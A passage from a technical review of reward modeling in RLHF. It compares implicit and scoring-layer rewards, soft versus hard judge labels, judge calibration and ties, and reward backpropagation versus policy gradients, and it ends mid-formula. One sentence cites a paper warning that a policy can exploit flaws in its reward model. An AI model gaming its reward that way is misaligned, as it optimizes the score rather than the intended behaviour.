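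Ordinary preference data produced a smaller but substantial gap. The researchers trained six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on either UltraFeedback, which covers general requests, or RewardMATH, a mathematics dataset. They updated all the weights, so the results don't depend on the proof's assumption of fixed hidden states. The table gives the percentage of pairs that each kind of reward model ranked correctly.

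| Training data | Test data | Scoring layer | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Held-out UltraFeedback | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| UltraFeedback | Paraphrases and translations | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| RewardMATH | Held-out RewardMATH | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| RewardMATH | Other mathematics problems | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| RewardMATH | General requests and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

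The scoring layer did better when the wording changed but the subject stayed the same. The implicit reward had a clear lead when models trained on general requests had to judge mathematics and code, so neither design is better for every use. Razin and colleagues don't explain that lead. Robustness to wording seems more important for a policy that will write many new versions of familiar answers. The scoring layer also separated good and bad responses by wider margins, which should speed up learning, since earlier work by Razin found that policy gradients learn slowly when scores are close together.

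*RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of how well reward models handle varied preferences, reports a similar result for newer models. The implicit reward from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with DPO averaged 55.4, while several reward models of similar size with scoring layers averaged between 61.9 and 70.0. These models had different training data, so this comparison, unlike the controlled experiments, can't show that the scoring method caused the difference.

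Razin and colleagues also tested a reward model that reads the prompt and response, then answers whether the response is good. Its score is the probability it gives to "Yes". This model behaved like the one with a scoring layer, so using a probability as a reward doesn't in itself cause the weakness. The model computes the probability of "Yes" after reading the whole response, while an implicit reward adds up the probabilities of the response's own words.

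## Whether a preference label should be a decoded verdict or a probability

Human comparisons are slow and expensive to collect, so developers often have a language model choose between two responses instead. The label can record either the model's verdict or the probability it gave to each possible verdict.

### What a hard label discards

A hard label names one winner, and a soft label stores a probability. If $q$ is the probability that A is better and $d$ is A's score minus B's, the reward model's loss on the pair is

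$$L=-q\log\sigma(d)-(1-q)\log\sigma(-d)$$

With $q$ at 1, this is the usual Bradley-Terry loss for a pair that A won. The derivative with respect to $d$ is $\sigma(d)-q$, which is zero when the reward model's prediction equals the label. The best score gap is therefore

$$d^*=\log\frac{q}{1-q}$$

If a judge gives A a probability of 0.6, the loss is lowest when A's score is higher by $d = \log 1.5$, or about 0.41. The loss is 0.67 at that gap and 1.25 at a gap of 3, so training brings the scores back together if the gap grows too large. With a hard label for A, the derivative of the loss with respect to $d$ is $\sigma(d)-1$, which never reaches zero, so a wider gap always lowers the loss on that pair. A hard label also treats probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 alike, although the gaps that minimize the loss for those probabilities are 0.04 and 4.60.

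How much a hard label distorts training depends on how the program decodes the judge's verdict. Suppose the judge gives A a probability of 0.6 in each of 100 similar pairs. If the program samples the verdicts, about 60 will favor A, and the average loss will be close to the soft-label loss, so a soft label provides the same target with less noise. If the program always takes the most likely verdict, all 100 will favor A, and the reward model will learn to prefer A with near certainty. Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, describes setting the judge's temperature to 0 as a common way to make its ratings less variable, but this removes the noise by turning every 0.6 into a 1.

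Direct preference optimization can use the same loss, with the difference in implicit rewards as $d$. With $\beta$ at 0.1 and a label of 0.6, the loss is lowest when the log-probability ratio has moved by about 4.1 in A's favor, whereas with a hard label the loss keeps falling as the ratio moves further.

### Labels from log-probabilities

In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues trained Anthropic's assistant to be harmless without human labels for harmlessness. The policy wrote two responses to each prompt. A judge, usually a language model with only pretraining, read the conversation, the responses marked (A) and (B), and one of 16 written principles for choosing between them. The label was the judge's probabilities for "(A)" and "(B)", scaled to sum to one. The researchers trained the reward model on 182,831 of these comparisons and 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness.

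Bai and colleagues report that soft labels led to much better results than hard ones, but they give no figures for the difference. They suspected that soft labels helped because the judge's probabilities were fairly well calibrated, meaning that answers it gave with 70% confidence were right about 70% of the time.

Asking the judge to reason step by step made it more accurate but pushed its soft labels close to 0 or 1, because the reasoning usually stated which response was better before the program read the probabilities. Bai and colleagues therefore clamped the probabilities. Limiting them to between 20% and 80% slightly improved results, and a range of 40% to 60% improved results further. Without clamping, the policy learned to give more extreme responses.

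Clamping may have helped mainly by making the optimization gentler, so its success doesn't show that the judge's degree of confidence was useful. If nearly every probability is close to 0 or 1, nearly every clamped label is 0.4 or 0.6, which indicates only the winner. But clamping reduces the best score gap from 4.60, for a label of 0.99, to 0.41. With $\beta$ at 0.05, a gap of 4.60 makes the best policy's preference for A over B about $10^{40}$ times stronger than the reference model's, while a gap of 0.41 makes it about 3,300 times stronger.

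Another way to recover the judge's uncertainty is to sample several chains of reasoning and average their final probabilities. If 60% of the chains end with 0.99 for A and the rest with 0.01, the average is about 0.6. Bai and colleagues found that averaging five chains slightly improved accuracy on 438 test comparisons. But *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) found that averaging consistently lowered agreement with human choices. Both tests measured whether the judge picked the right winner, so neither shows whether averaging makes better soft labels.

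Lee and colleagues, at Google, used a similar labeling method with PaLM 2 as the judge. They applied a softmax to the log-probabilities of the tokens "1" and "2" and trained the reward model on the resulting soft labels. People preferred this policy's summaries to those of a supervised baseline 71% of the time, compared with 73% for a policy trained on human labels. When people compared the two policies directly, they chose each half the time.

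Lee and colleagues' results show that soft labels, taken from a judge's probabilities, can work about as well as human labels. They chose soft labels for their simplicity and extra information, not because they had outperformed hard labels in a training run, so the results don't show that the probabilities were necessary.

### Answer order

A judge may favor a response because of where it appears in the prompt. Lee and colleagues showed each pair to the judge twice, swapping the order. The largest PaLM 2 model chose the same position both times in 18% of pairs, and the smallest did so in 56%. In those cases, the largest model nearly always chose the first response and the smallest the second.

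With soft labels, a program can average the judge's results from the two response orders. If the judge gives A a probability of 0.9 when A comes first and 0.4 when it comes second, the label is 0.65. If the judge gives 0.9 to whichever response comes first, the label is 0.5.

With hard labels, developers can discard pairs on which the two verdicts disagree. *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* (2026) describes a small project that kept 307 of 382 pairs this way and used them for direct preference optimization. After the first round of training, the tuned model won 18 comparisons on a held-out test, lost two and tied four.

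Averaging keeps more data, but a label of 0.5 trains the reward model to give both responses the same score, even if one is clearly better and the judge's position bias hid the difference. Discarding the pair avoids this error. Averaging therefore makes more sense for a judge with a slight position bias than for one like the smallest PaLM 2 model, whose choice depended on position in more than half the pairs.

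### Reading scores from generative reward models

A generative reward model judges by producing tokens rather than by using a separate scoring layer. *Generative Verifiers* (2024) fine-tunes a language model to answer "Yes" after a correct solution and "No" after an incorrect one. Like the model that Razin and colleagues tested, it uses the probability of "Yes" as its score. Two solutions with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.60 would both decode to "Yes", but the probabilities still rank the first as more likely to be correct.

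Other designs use the probabilities of different tokens. *Reward Auditor* (2025) describes a model that compares two responses and uses the log-probability of the letter naming the winner as the reward. In *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025), a verifier compares a response with a reference answer, and its confidence becomes the reward for reinforcement learning. But decoded verdicts are still used. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) restricts judges from the GPT-5 family to a "winner" field containing 0 or 1.

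A judge can also grade each response separately. Suppose it gives one response a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of an 8, and another a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of a 6. Decoding the most likely grade gives both a 7. Averaging the grades, weighted by probability, gives the first 7.4 and the second 6.6.

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared these methods across four judges and several prompt formats. Averaging was more accurate than taking the most likely answer in 92 of 120 cases. The table gives results on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs with known preferences, for two judges that graded responses from 1 to 9 without writing out any reasoning. A tie earned half a point.

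| Percentage | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the most likely grade | 84.0 | 72.2 |
| Accuracy of the average grade | 88.0 | 79.3 |
| Pairs tied on the most likely grade | 17 | 35 |
| Accuracy of the average grade on those ties | 72 | 69 |

Breaking ties accounts for nearly all of the improvement. GPT-4o's most likely grades tied on 17% of pairs, and each tie earned half a point. Averaging chose correctly on 72% of those pairs, which adds about 3.7 points to the total, close to the actual gain of 4.0. A finer scale did not replace averaging, because even when the judges graded from 1 to 99, their most likely grades tied on 20% of pairs for GPT-4o and 24% for Llama.

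Reasoning before grading reduced the benefit of averaging because it concentrated the judge's probability on fewer grades, as it had with the labels in *Constitutional AI*. It cut the spread of GPT-4o's grades on RewardBench by more than half. Llama's average grade was right 72.7% of the time with reasoning and 79.3% without it. But smaller judges often needed reasoning to choose directly between two responses. Prometheus-2-7B, an open model built for judging, fell from 75.4% to 33.4% on one such test when it had to answer without reasoning. These judges date from 2023 and 2024, so newer models trained to reason may behave differently.

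Ties are still common with a newer judge. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5 graded responses from 0 to 100 at temperature 0. It used only about 20 different grades, and about two-thirds of the comparisons between responses to the same prompt were ties. Picking the highest-graded of four responses, with ties broken at random, achieved only 21% of the improvement over random choice that a perfect judge would have achieved.

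Landesberg broke most of the ties by asking GPT-5 which of two responses was better, without reading any probabilities. On 7,000 pairs, ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9%, and the share of the possible improvement achieved rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. About 500 of the pairs were deliberately easy, which inflated the results. Still, the judge could distinguish many responses that it had graded the same.

A strong judge's probabilities add less when it compares two responses directly. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, averaging raised GPT-4o's accuracy on direct comparisons without reasoning from 89.7% to 90.5%. But ranking eight responses by comparing every pair takes 28 comparisons, while grading them separately takes only eight queries. Reinforcement learning also usually needs a score for each response, which makes average grades more convenient.

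Lee and colleagues used an average grade directly as the reward. Their judge assigned a probability to each rating from 1 to 10, and the reward was the probability-weighted average, rescaled to between −1 and 1. People preferred the resulting summaries 60% of the time to those of a policy that used a reward model trained on the same judge's comparisons. Lee and colleagues suggested that direct grading helped because a fixed reward model becomes outdated as the policy changes. Training for both policies used the judge's probabilities, so this comparison doesn't measure the benefit of using probabilities either.

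### Training a judge on its average grade

REAL, the method from Zhang and colleagues described earlier, trains a judge to produce an accurate average grade. Without such training, averaging over the digits made little difference. Across four benchmarks, averaging raised the mean correlation with the reference grades from 59.1 to 60.7 for Prometheus-2-7B and from 43.6 to 43.7 for Qwen3-8B, where 100 is perfect. Kendall's τ, which measures agreement only on the order of the responses, fell for both models.

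Using the average grade during training made a bigger difference. Zhang and colleagues started with a Mistral-7B judge that had a correlation of 63.2 after supervised training. Reinforcement learning that penalized the squared error of the decoded grade raised the correlation only to 63.4. Applying the same penalty to the average grade raised it to 66.0, and adding a reward for the log-probability of the correct grade raised it to 67.9.

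Decoded grades can hide differences between chains of reasoning. Suppose the correct grade is 5. After one chain, the judge gives 5 a probability of 0.9, and after another, 0.8, with the remaining probability on 4. The decoded grade is 5 in both cases, so the chains receive the same reward and the policy gradient favors neither. The probability-weighted average grades are 4.9 and 4.8, with squared errors of 0.01 and 0.04, so training on these errors can favor the first chain.

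When Zhang and colleagues turned off the part of the update that trains the grade by backpropagation, the correlation was still 67.3, so most of the improvement came from giving the policy gradient a more informative reward.

The gains came on the three benchmarks that differed from the training data. On the fourth, which resembled the training data, REAL scored 93.2, slightly below the starting judge's 93.9. These results all measure agreement with reference grades, which may not predict how good a policy trained with the judge would be.

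### Whether the probabilities are reliable

Bai and colleagues relied on the calibration of a pretrained judge, but many judges today are assistants that have been trained further. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reviews earlier findings that pretrained models' next-token probabilities are generally well calibrated, and that supervised fine-tuning and RLHF make this calibration significantly worse. So the success of soft labels in *Constitutional AI* may not carry over to other judges.

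A developer could instead ask the judge to state a probability in words. In Landesberg's tests, GPT-5's stated probabilities differed from its actual accuracy by an average of 12 percentage points, and its token probabilities by 27. But *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which the stated confidence of models trained with reinforcement learning was usually worse than their token probabilities. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) shows that the better method can change with how researchers measure confidence, even when the answers stay the same, which helps explain such disagreements. Developers therefore can't assume either method is reliable for a new judge without testing it against human choices.

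A judge's overconfidence isn't by itself a reason to prefer hard labels. Suppose a judge gives its choices a probability of 0.9 but agrees with people only 75% of the time. The score gap should be 1.10, but training on the soft label pushes it toward 2.20. A hard label made from the judge's most likely verdict is even more overconfident, because it puts no limit on the gap. A developer with some human labels could correct the soft ones by halving the judge's log-odds, which would turn 0.9 into 0.75 and 0.6 into 0.55. Neither this correction nor switching to hard labels would fix a judge that consistently prefers the wrong kind of answer, such as a longer one.

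Some companies don't let users see their models' token probabilities. *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025) lists two ways to get soft labels from text alone. One is to prompt the model for a number. The other is to prompt it for a verdict many times and record how often it picks A. The second method needs many verdicts to give a precise estimate. If the true probability is 0.6, an estimate from ten verdicts has a standard error of 0.15, and reducing that to 0.05 takes about 100 verdicts.

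Stated numbers tend to cluster on a few values. When token probabilities are available, *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) proposes averaging over the possible digits at each position, as Zhang and colleagues did for a single digit. With two digits, this can go wrong because the second depends on the first. Suppose a model is equally likely to write 89 or 91 and happens to write 91. The first digit averages 8.5, but the second, read after the 9, is 1. The result is 85 + 1 = 86, lower than either number.

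### Human disagreement and uncertain labels

One person's comparison usually gives a hard label, but averaging several people's votes gives a probability. If six of ten people prefer A, the soft label is 0.6. Wang and colleagues averaged votes this way for all of MT-Bench, one of their datasets, which has several human judgments for each pair. The judgments were unanimous for only 1,132 of 1,814 pairs. GPT-4o's mean squared error against the soft labels was 0.145 with its most likely grades and 0.097 with its average grades. The average grades, which also picked more winners, were therefore closer to the split among people.

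Most human preference datasets have only one judgment per pair. Collecting single judgments loses less information than taking a language model's most likely verdict, because people's choices vary. If 60% of annotators would prefer A in each of 100 similar pairs, about 60 of the labels will favor A, and the reward model can learn the split. A majority vote on each pair would erase that split, just as decoding the most likely verdict does.

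People can also record how much better one response is. Lambert writes that developers usually reduce such ratings to a winner and a loser. For its open model Llama 2, Meta instead subtracted a margin from the score gap in the loss, to widen the gap when one response was clearly better. The Llama 3 team removed the margin after its benefits shrank with scale. A margin is different from a soft label. If everyone agrees that response A is slightly better, the label should be 1 and the margin should be small.

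Soft labels can hurt when the probability measures something other than uncertainty about the preference. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) trained models to score individual steps in mathematical solutions. A language model completed the solution eight times from each step, and the step's soft label was the share of completions that reached the right answer. Hard and soft labels performed about equally well on the original data, but hard labels did substantially better after unreliable examples were filtered out.

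A step can be correct even if the model makes a mistake later. If five of eight completions from a correct step succeed, the step gets a label of 0.625, which makes it harder for the reward model to distinguish from an incorrect one. Eight completions also give a noisy estimate of the success rate, with a standard error of up to 0.18. A mathematical step is either correct or incorrect, while people can reasonably disagree about which of two summaries is better.

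## Whether reward backpropagation outperforms policy gradients in trials

Policy gradients point in the right direction on average but may need many samples to be reliable. Reward backpropagation can give a steadier gradient, but the one-word example showed that it may point in the wrong direction. How often this happens depends on the reward model and the policy, so the two methods need to be compared in trials. The most direct comparison for a language model is GRADE, which Nel posted in December 2025. Researchers have also tried reward backpropagation in dialogue systems, speech synthesis, DNA design and image generation, where conditions often suit it better.

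### The film-review experiment

Nel gave Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, the opening sentence or two of a film review and trained it to continue the review in a positive tone for up to 64 tokens. Training used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. The reward model was a second, frozen copy of Qwen3-4B with a small sentiment classifier on top. The classifier was trained on 5,000 labeled reviews and correctly labeled more than 90% of held-out ones.

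Four methods each trained a policy for 250 steps in batches of 16 prompts, with the same learning rate and a KL penalty of 0.1. The reward model then scored the policies' continuations of 25,000 held-out reviews.

| Method | Test reward | Best validation reward | Gradient noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel-softmax with the straight-through estimator | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.003 |
| REINFORCE | 0.617 | 0.654 | 0.050 |
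| Gumbel-softmax alone | 0.590 | 0.587 | 68.44 |
| PPO | 0.510 | 0.573 | not given |

The paper emphasizes the straight-through version's 50% lead over PPO, but that version led REINFORCE, the stronger baseline, by 24%. Both Gumbel-softmax runs took about two hours on one processor, compared with one hour for REINFORCE, so REINFORCE could have trained for twice as many steps in the same time.

### Weaknesses in the comparison

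The straight-through run reached a KL divergence of 10 to 12 from the reference model, while REINFORCE stayed near zero. REINFORCE had therefore barely changed the model, so its score of 0.617 may not be far above the untrained model's. Nel doesn't report the untrained model's score, so it is hard to tell how much any of the methods improved on it.

The drift also lowers the winner's score under its own training objective. With a KL penalty coefficient of 0.1, a divergence of 11 subtracts 1.1 from its reward of 0.763, leaving −0.34. REINFORCE's score stays close to its reward of 0.617. The rewards appear to be the classifier's probabilities of positive sentiment, which can't exceed 1, so no gain in reward could offset that much drift. However, Nel reports that this run's loss fell throughout training, which doesn't fit these figures, so the plotted divergence may differ from the one in the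 loss. A fair test would compare rewards at equal divergence, as Rafailov and colleagues did when they tested direct preference optimization on film reviews.

The significance tests are weak too. They compare the rewards from the last 20% of training steps in each run and give p-values below 0.001 for every comparison with the straight-through version. But successive steps of one run start from nearly the same weights, so their rewards aren't independent measurements. The tests can't show whether the ranking would hold with a different random seed, and the paper reports no repeated runs.

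Gumbel-softmax's training rewards are also not directly comparable with the other methods' rewards, because they are scores for mixtures of tokens rather than real tokens. The mixtures scored around 0.35 in training, but the same policy scored 0.590 when it generated real text.

The straight-through policy scored higher on the test set than on the validation set, which Nel takes as a sign that it generalizes well. The higher score may instead reflect additional training. Validation took place every 100 steps, so the last check may have come at step 200, when the reward was still rising and 50 steps of training were left.

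The paper attributes the straight-through version's success to its low gradient noise. But noise matters only relative to the size of the gradient, and shrinking a gradient to one-tenth its size also shrinks its noise to one-tenth. AdamW, the optimizer in all four runs, largely cancels such differences in size. The ratio of noise to the average gradient would be more informative, but the paper doesn't report it.

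Gumbel-softmax alone had a noise of 68.44, more than 1,300 times REINFORCE's, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that Gumbel-softmax gradients never vary more than REINFORCE gradients. Nel reports exploding gradients in this run and suggests that the mismatch between soft and real tokens caused them.

The high temperature may have made that mismatch worse. It was scheduled to fall from 2.0 to 0.5 over 2,000 steps, but training stopped after 250, when it was still about 1.82. At that temperature, the noisy totals of 2.1, 2.5 and −0.3 in the earlier three-token example would give weights of 0.40, 0.50 and 0.11. The reward model therefore received blurred mixtures throughout training, and the run doesn't show how Gumbel-softmax would perform at a lower temperature. The straight-through version is less affected, because the temperature changes only its derivative.

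The task may also favor reward backpropagation. Adding "wonderful" to a review tends to make it more positive regardless of the other words, so a sentiment score may be close to a sum of contributions from individual words, the kind of reward on which relaxations work best. Human preferences often depend on how words combine, as when a correct name makes a sentence true. The experiment can't show whether readers would like the reviews, because it used no human preferences and took its test scores from the same classifier that training optimized.

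The experiment also left out RLOO, which beat PPO and REINFORCE in trials by Ahmadian and colleagues. GRADE's result is a good reason to run a larger trial with RLOO, several seeds and equal KL divergence, but it's too weak to justify replacing policy gradients.

### Small gains in dialogue

In an earlier language trial, *Fantastic Rewards and How to Tame Them*, Feng, Yang and colleagues (2023) repeated their runs with five random seeds for each setting. They used MultiWOZ 2.0, a collection of dialogues about travel and local services, to train systems that help users with tasks such as booking a hotel. They ranked whole dialogues with an automatic score, then trained a reward model to score individual turns so that each dialogue's total score matched the ranking.

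The results use the same automatic score, which is the average of two percentages (how often the system offers something suitable and how often it answers every request) plus BLEU, a measure of word overlap with reference replies. The policy learned by imitating replies from the dataset, with more weight on those the reward model scored highly. Adding a Gumbel-softmax reward gradient changed the scores as follows.

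| Reward model's loss | Without reward gradient | With reward gradient |
|---|---|---|
| RewardNet, which uses the dialogues' scores | 106.27 | 106.83 |
| RewardMLE, which uses only their order | 106.40 | 106.54 |

The best earlier system scored 104.78, so better reward models accounted for most of the progress. The further gain also came from different measures in the two systems. With RewardNet, BLEU rose from 17.74 to 18.35 and the other two measures barely changed. With RewardMLE, BLEU fell from 18.97 to 18.04, but the share of dialogues with a suitable offer rose from 91.49% to 93.09%. A small change to the RewardMLE loss raised its score to 106.77 without any reward gradient. But giving the reward gradient five times as much weight raised the RewardNet system's score to about 107.2, so the main results may understate the gradient's benefit.

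These runs compare training with a reward gradient to training without one. Feng and colleagues compared Gumbel-softmax with REINFORCE only on a toy problem, in which a program picks a number $x$ from 1 to 30 and scores $0.5 + x/900$. With one sample per update, Gumbel-softmax learned to pick 30, while REINFORCE converged on a lower number.

A baseline would probably have made the results much closer. All the scores lie between 0.501 and 0.533, so plain REINFORCE multiplies every update by about 0.5, whichever number the program picks. At the start of training, the update to each logit therefore has a variance of about 0.009, the same order of magnitude as in the paper. Subtracting the average score would cut that variance to about 0.000003, close to the paper's figure for Gumbel-softmax. The score also increases linearly with $x$, which favors relaxations such as Gumbel-softmax.

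### Soft tokens with a policy gradient

Some methods, such as SofT-GRPO, use Gumbel-softmax without differentiating the reward. SofT-GRPO is a policy-gradient method, and its reward depends only on whether the final answer is right. *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (Asadulaev, Ognev and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless cites it as an example of direct backpropagation outperforming reinforcement learning.

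Zheng, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *SofT-GRPO*, wanted to train models that reason in soft tokens before writing an answer in ordinary text. Reinforcement learning needs varied responses to compare, so they add Gumbel noise to the log-probabilities and treat the noisy values as the policy's actions. For a token with noise $\epsilon_i$, the derivative of the action's log-probability with respect to that token's log-probability is

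$$1 - e^{-\epsilon_i}$$

With the earlier noise values of 0.1, 1.5 and −0.3, the derivatives are 0.10, 0.78 and −0.35. SofT-GRPO multiplies them by the response's advantage, so after a better-than-average response, the update favors the tokens that the noise boosted, especially the second.

Zheng and colleagues report that, in models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, accuracy averaged 0.13 points higher with soft tokens than with GRPO on ordinary tokens. The share of problems solved in at least one of 32 attempts was 2.19 points higher. These results are evidence for reasoning with soft tokens, but they don't measure the value of a reward model's derivative, which the method doesn't use.

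### Speech tokens with a known transcript

Reward backpropagation suits speech synthesis better than open-ended writing. In many recent systems, a language model turns text into speech tokens, and other networks turn those tokens into sound. Scoring the sound requires running those networks on every sample. *Differentiable Reward Optimization*, or DiffRO, avoids this by scoring the tokens directly.

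In DiffRO, the method in *Differentiable Reward Optimization for LLM based TTS system* (2025), a speech recognizer predicts words from the language model's tokens. The reward is the log-probability the recognizer gives to the text the system had to read aloud. If it gives three words probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the reward is log 0.36, or −1.02. Making the last word clear enough to raise its probability to 0.8 would increase the reward to −0.55. Gumbel-softmax carries the derivative from the recognizer back to the language model, and this replaces PPO or direct preference optimization. *Explore the Reinforcement Learning for the LLM based ASR and TTS system* (2025) describes DiffRO with the hard form of Gumbel-softmax, in which the recognizer receives a single token at each position.

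This setup removes several obstacles. The recognizer takes as input the same speech tokens that the policy outputs, so the vocabularies match. The correct transcript is also known in advance, as the correct grade was in REAL, so confidence in the wrong words is not rewarded.

*CosyVoice 3* (2025) applies DiffRO to a large speech system, adding a KL penalty along with rewards for qualities such as emotion and predicted listener ratings. These rewards are closer to those in RLHF because they have no exact answer. *RRPO* (2025), which trains emotional speech models, describes DiffRO's low-variance updates as an advantage but warns that the policy can exploit flaws in the reward model. The paper adds regularization to make the reward model more robust.

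CosyVoice 3 shows that reward backpropagation can be practical in a large system that generates tokens. It is weaker evidence that the method outperforms policy gradients, because avoiding sound generation and a reinforcement-learning loop would be attractive even if the results were only as good as those of policy gradients.

### DNA, proteins and diffusion language models

Discrete diffusion models also generate tokens, but they start with a fully masked sequence and fill it in over many steps, in any order. *Fine-Tuning Discrete Diffusion Models via Reward Optimization* (Wang, Uehara and colleagues, 2024) used reward backpropagation to train such models to design DNA and proteins. Its method, DRAKES, replaces the random choice at each step with Gumbel-softmax at a low temperature and feeds the resulting mixture of tokens into the next step. A reward model scores the final mixture, and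 the derivative passes back through every step.

The rewards were predictions of how strongly a DNA sequence would activate a gene and how stable a protein would be. DNA has four bases and proteins have 20 standard amino acids, so a mixture here combines far fewer options than a mixture over a language model's vocabulary.

Like RLHF, DRAKES includes a KL penalty, which it uses to discourage sequences that score well but couldn't exist in nature. Wang and colleagues prove that, for a sufficiently flexible model, the best policy has the same form as in RLHF, so DRAKES changes only how training searches for that policy. The proof covers the ideal objective and doesn't guarantee that training with the biased Gumbel-softmax gradient will find that policy.

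Zekri and Boullé (2025) object in *Fine-Tuning Discrete Diffusion Models with Policy Gradient Methods* that DRAKES can't use rewards without derivatives and that backpropagating through a large reward model takes too much memory. Their alternative, SEPO, applies policy gradients to discrete diffusion models. These models don't directly give the probability of a finished sequence, but they estimate, as a ratio, how much more or less likely the sequence would be with one token changed. SEPO computes its update from these ratios, weights it by the advantage and limits its size as PPO does.

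The language experiment fine-tuned SEDD Medium, a diffusion model with 320 million parameters, using a reward model trained on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data. GPT-3.5 Turbo compared the tuned and untuned models' responses to 153 prompts. It preferred the model tuned with the better version of SEPO 73% to 76% of the time, depending on the number of generation steps. With so few prompts, each percentage has a standard error of about 3.5 points.

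The responses were still poor. When asked to compose a piano piece, the tuned model continued the instructions instead of carrying them out. Zekri and Boullé skipped supervised fine-tuning, which they acknowledge would have helped. The early preprint's main text has no direct comparison with DRAKES, so the argument for SEPO is that it allows a wider choice of rewards and needs less memory. Other researchers seem to have made a similar choice, since *A Survey on Diffusion Language Models* (2025) notes that most of the reinforcement-learning methods it covers for these models use policy gradients.

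### Images and other continuous outputs

Image generators avoid the main difficulty with backpropagating a reward because their outputs are continuous. A pixel can become slightly brighter and still be valid, but there are no valid words partway between two others. DRaFT and AlignProp, both from 2023, backpropagate a reward through the steps that turn noise into a picture. Wang and colleagues cite them as methods for fine-tuning continuous diffusion models, which they contrast with discrete diffusion, where the steps aren't differentiable.

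Suppose that $e$ in the curved reward from the one-word example, $R(e) = 5e - 4e^2$, is now the brightness of a pixel. The generator outputs $e = m + 0.1n$, where $m$ is adjustable and $n$ is random noise with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The true gradient of the average score with respect to $m$ is $5 - 8m$, or −0.6 when $m$ is 0.7. The reward model's slope at the sampled brightness also averages −0.6, so backpropagation gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient. A pixel can have a brightness of 0.69, which scores higher than 0.7. The same slope sent training in the wrong direction when the outputs were words, because the policy could never output 0.69.

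Backpropagation is also less noisy here. A single estimate has a standard deviation of 0.8, compared with 14.3 for REINFORCE without a baseline and 1.5 with the average score as the baseline. The gap should widen for a whole picture, because REINFORCE estimates the effects of many thousands of pixels from one score, while backpropagation computes a separate slope for each pixel.

Success with images supports using the reward model's derivative when the output can be changed slightly and the reward model was trained on similar outputs. It is therefore weak evidence about text.

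### Bias at jumps

Even with continuous outputs, backpropagating the reward can work poorly if the score changes suddenly. Robotics researchers have studied this with differentiable simulators, which predict a robot's motion and supply the derivatives of that motion. Policies can train on these derivatives or on scores alone. *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* (2022) shows that sudden changes, such as when objects touch, bias gradients computed from the simulator's derivatives. Estimates from scores alone remain unbiased, though they are often noisier.

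Suppose a robot throws a ball at a wall and scores 1 if the ball clears it. The ball's height above the top of the wall varies randomly, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one meter. Aiming slightly higher raises the chance of success at a rate of 0.40 per meter. But nearly every throw clears the wall or hits it by enough that a tiny change in height wouldn't change the score. The derivative of the score is therefore zero, so backpropagation doesn't adjust the aim.

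Replacing the jump with a steep curve a few millimeters wide only partly solves the problem. The average derivative is close to 0.40 again, but nearly all of it comes from the rare throws that pass very close to the top of the wall. With a sigmoid curve, $\sigma(h/0.001)$ for a height of $h$ meters, about 57% of batches of 100 throws contain no ball within 7 millimeters of the top, so their estimated gradient is almost zero. The remaining batches average about 0.93, more than twice the true value. The 2022 paper calls this "empirical bias", meaning that the estimate is accurate with enough samples but misleading with any realistic number. REINFORCE, using only the scores from 100 throws, gives 0.40 with a standard deviation of 0.06.

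Gumbel-softmax has the same problem at low temperatures. The simulator paper proposes an estimator that uses derivatives in smooth regions and scores near jumps. It would be harder to apply to a language model, which makes a jump every time it picks a token.

In *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?*, Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026) question how much the bias matters in robotics. They developed a simpler test that switches methods in nonsmooth regions and stays reliable with few samples. For robot-control tasks, they also introduced a method that weights the two kinds of gradient at each time step by the inverse of their variance, without looking for jumps. If the standard deviations are 0.5 and 0.1, for example, the noisier gradient gets 4% of the weight. They report strong results with this method, which suggests that controlling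 noise can be enough on some tasks.

That lesson may not apply to text. In the one-word example, the expected embedding's gradient had zero variance but the wrong sign, so inverse-variance weighting would give it all the weight.

### Whether policy gradients already carry similar information

Asadulaev and colleagues argue that ordinary policy-gradient training already approximates what reward backpropagation is meant to add. They try to explain why GRPO works well on long responses even though it has no value network to judge which tokens helped. They propose that backpropagation inside the policy carries an approximate value gradient, which measures how expected future reward would change if the policy's hidden state at one position changed slightly.

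Their exact result applies to an idealized policy whose output is a continuous quantity plus random noise, like the pixel above. For such a policy, the score-based and derivative-based estimates have the same average, which was −0.6 in the pixel example. If the whole process of generating and scoring a response is also differentiable, the GRPO update points, on average, in the same direction as full backpropagation. A language model picks tokens from a list, so this result doesn't apply to it directly.

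For real language models, the argument depends on attention, the mechanism that lets a transformer use earlier positions when it predicts the next token. The hidden state at position 10 affects the probability of the token at position 50. When training computes the derivative of that later token's log-probability, some of the signal therefore flows back to position 10. What it misses is the effect that changing the hidden state at position 10 would have on which token the policy picks there. Asadulaev and colleagues bound the size of the missing part at each position by

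$$C\sqrt{\frac{H_t}{\log |V|}}$$

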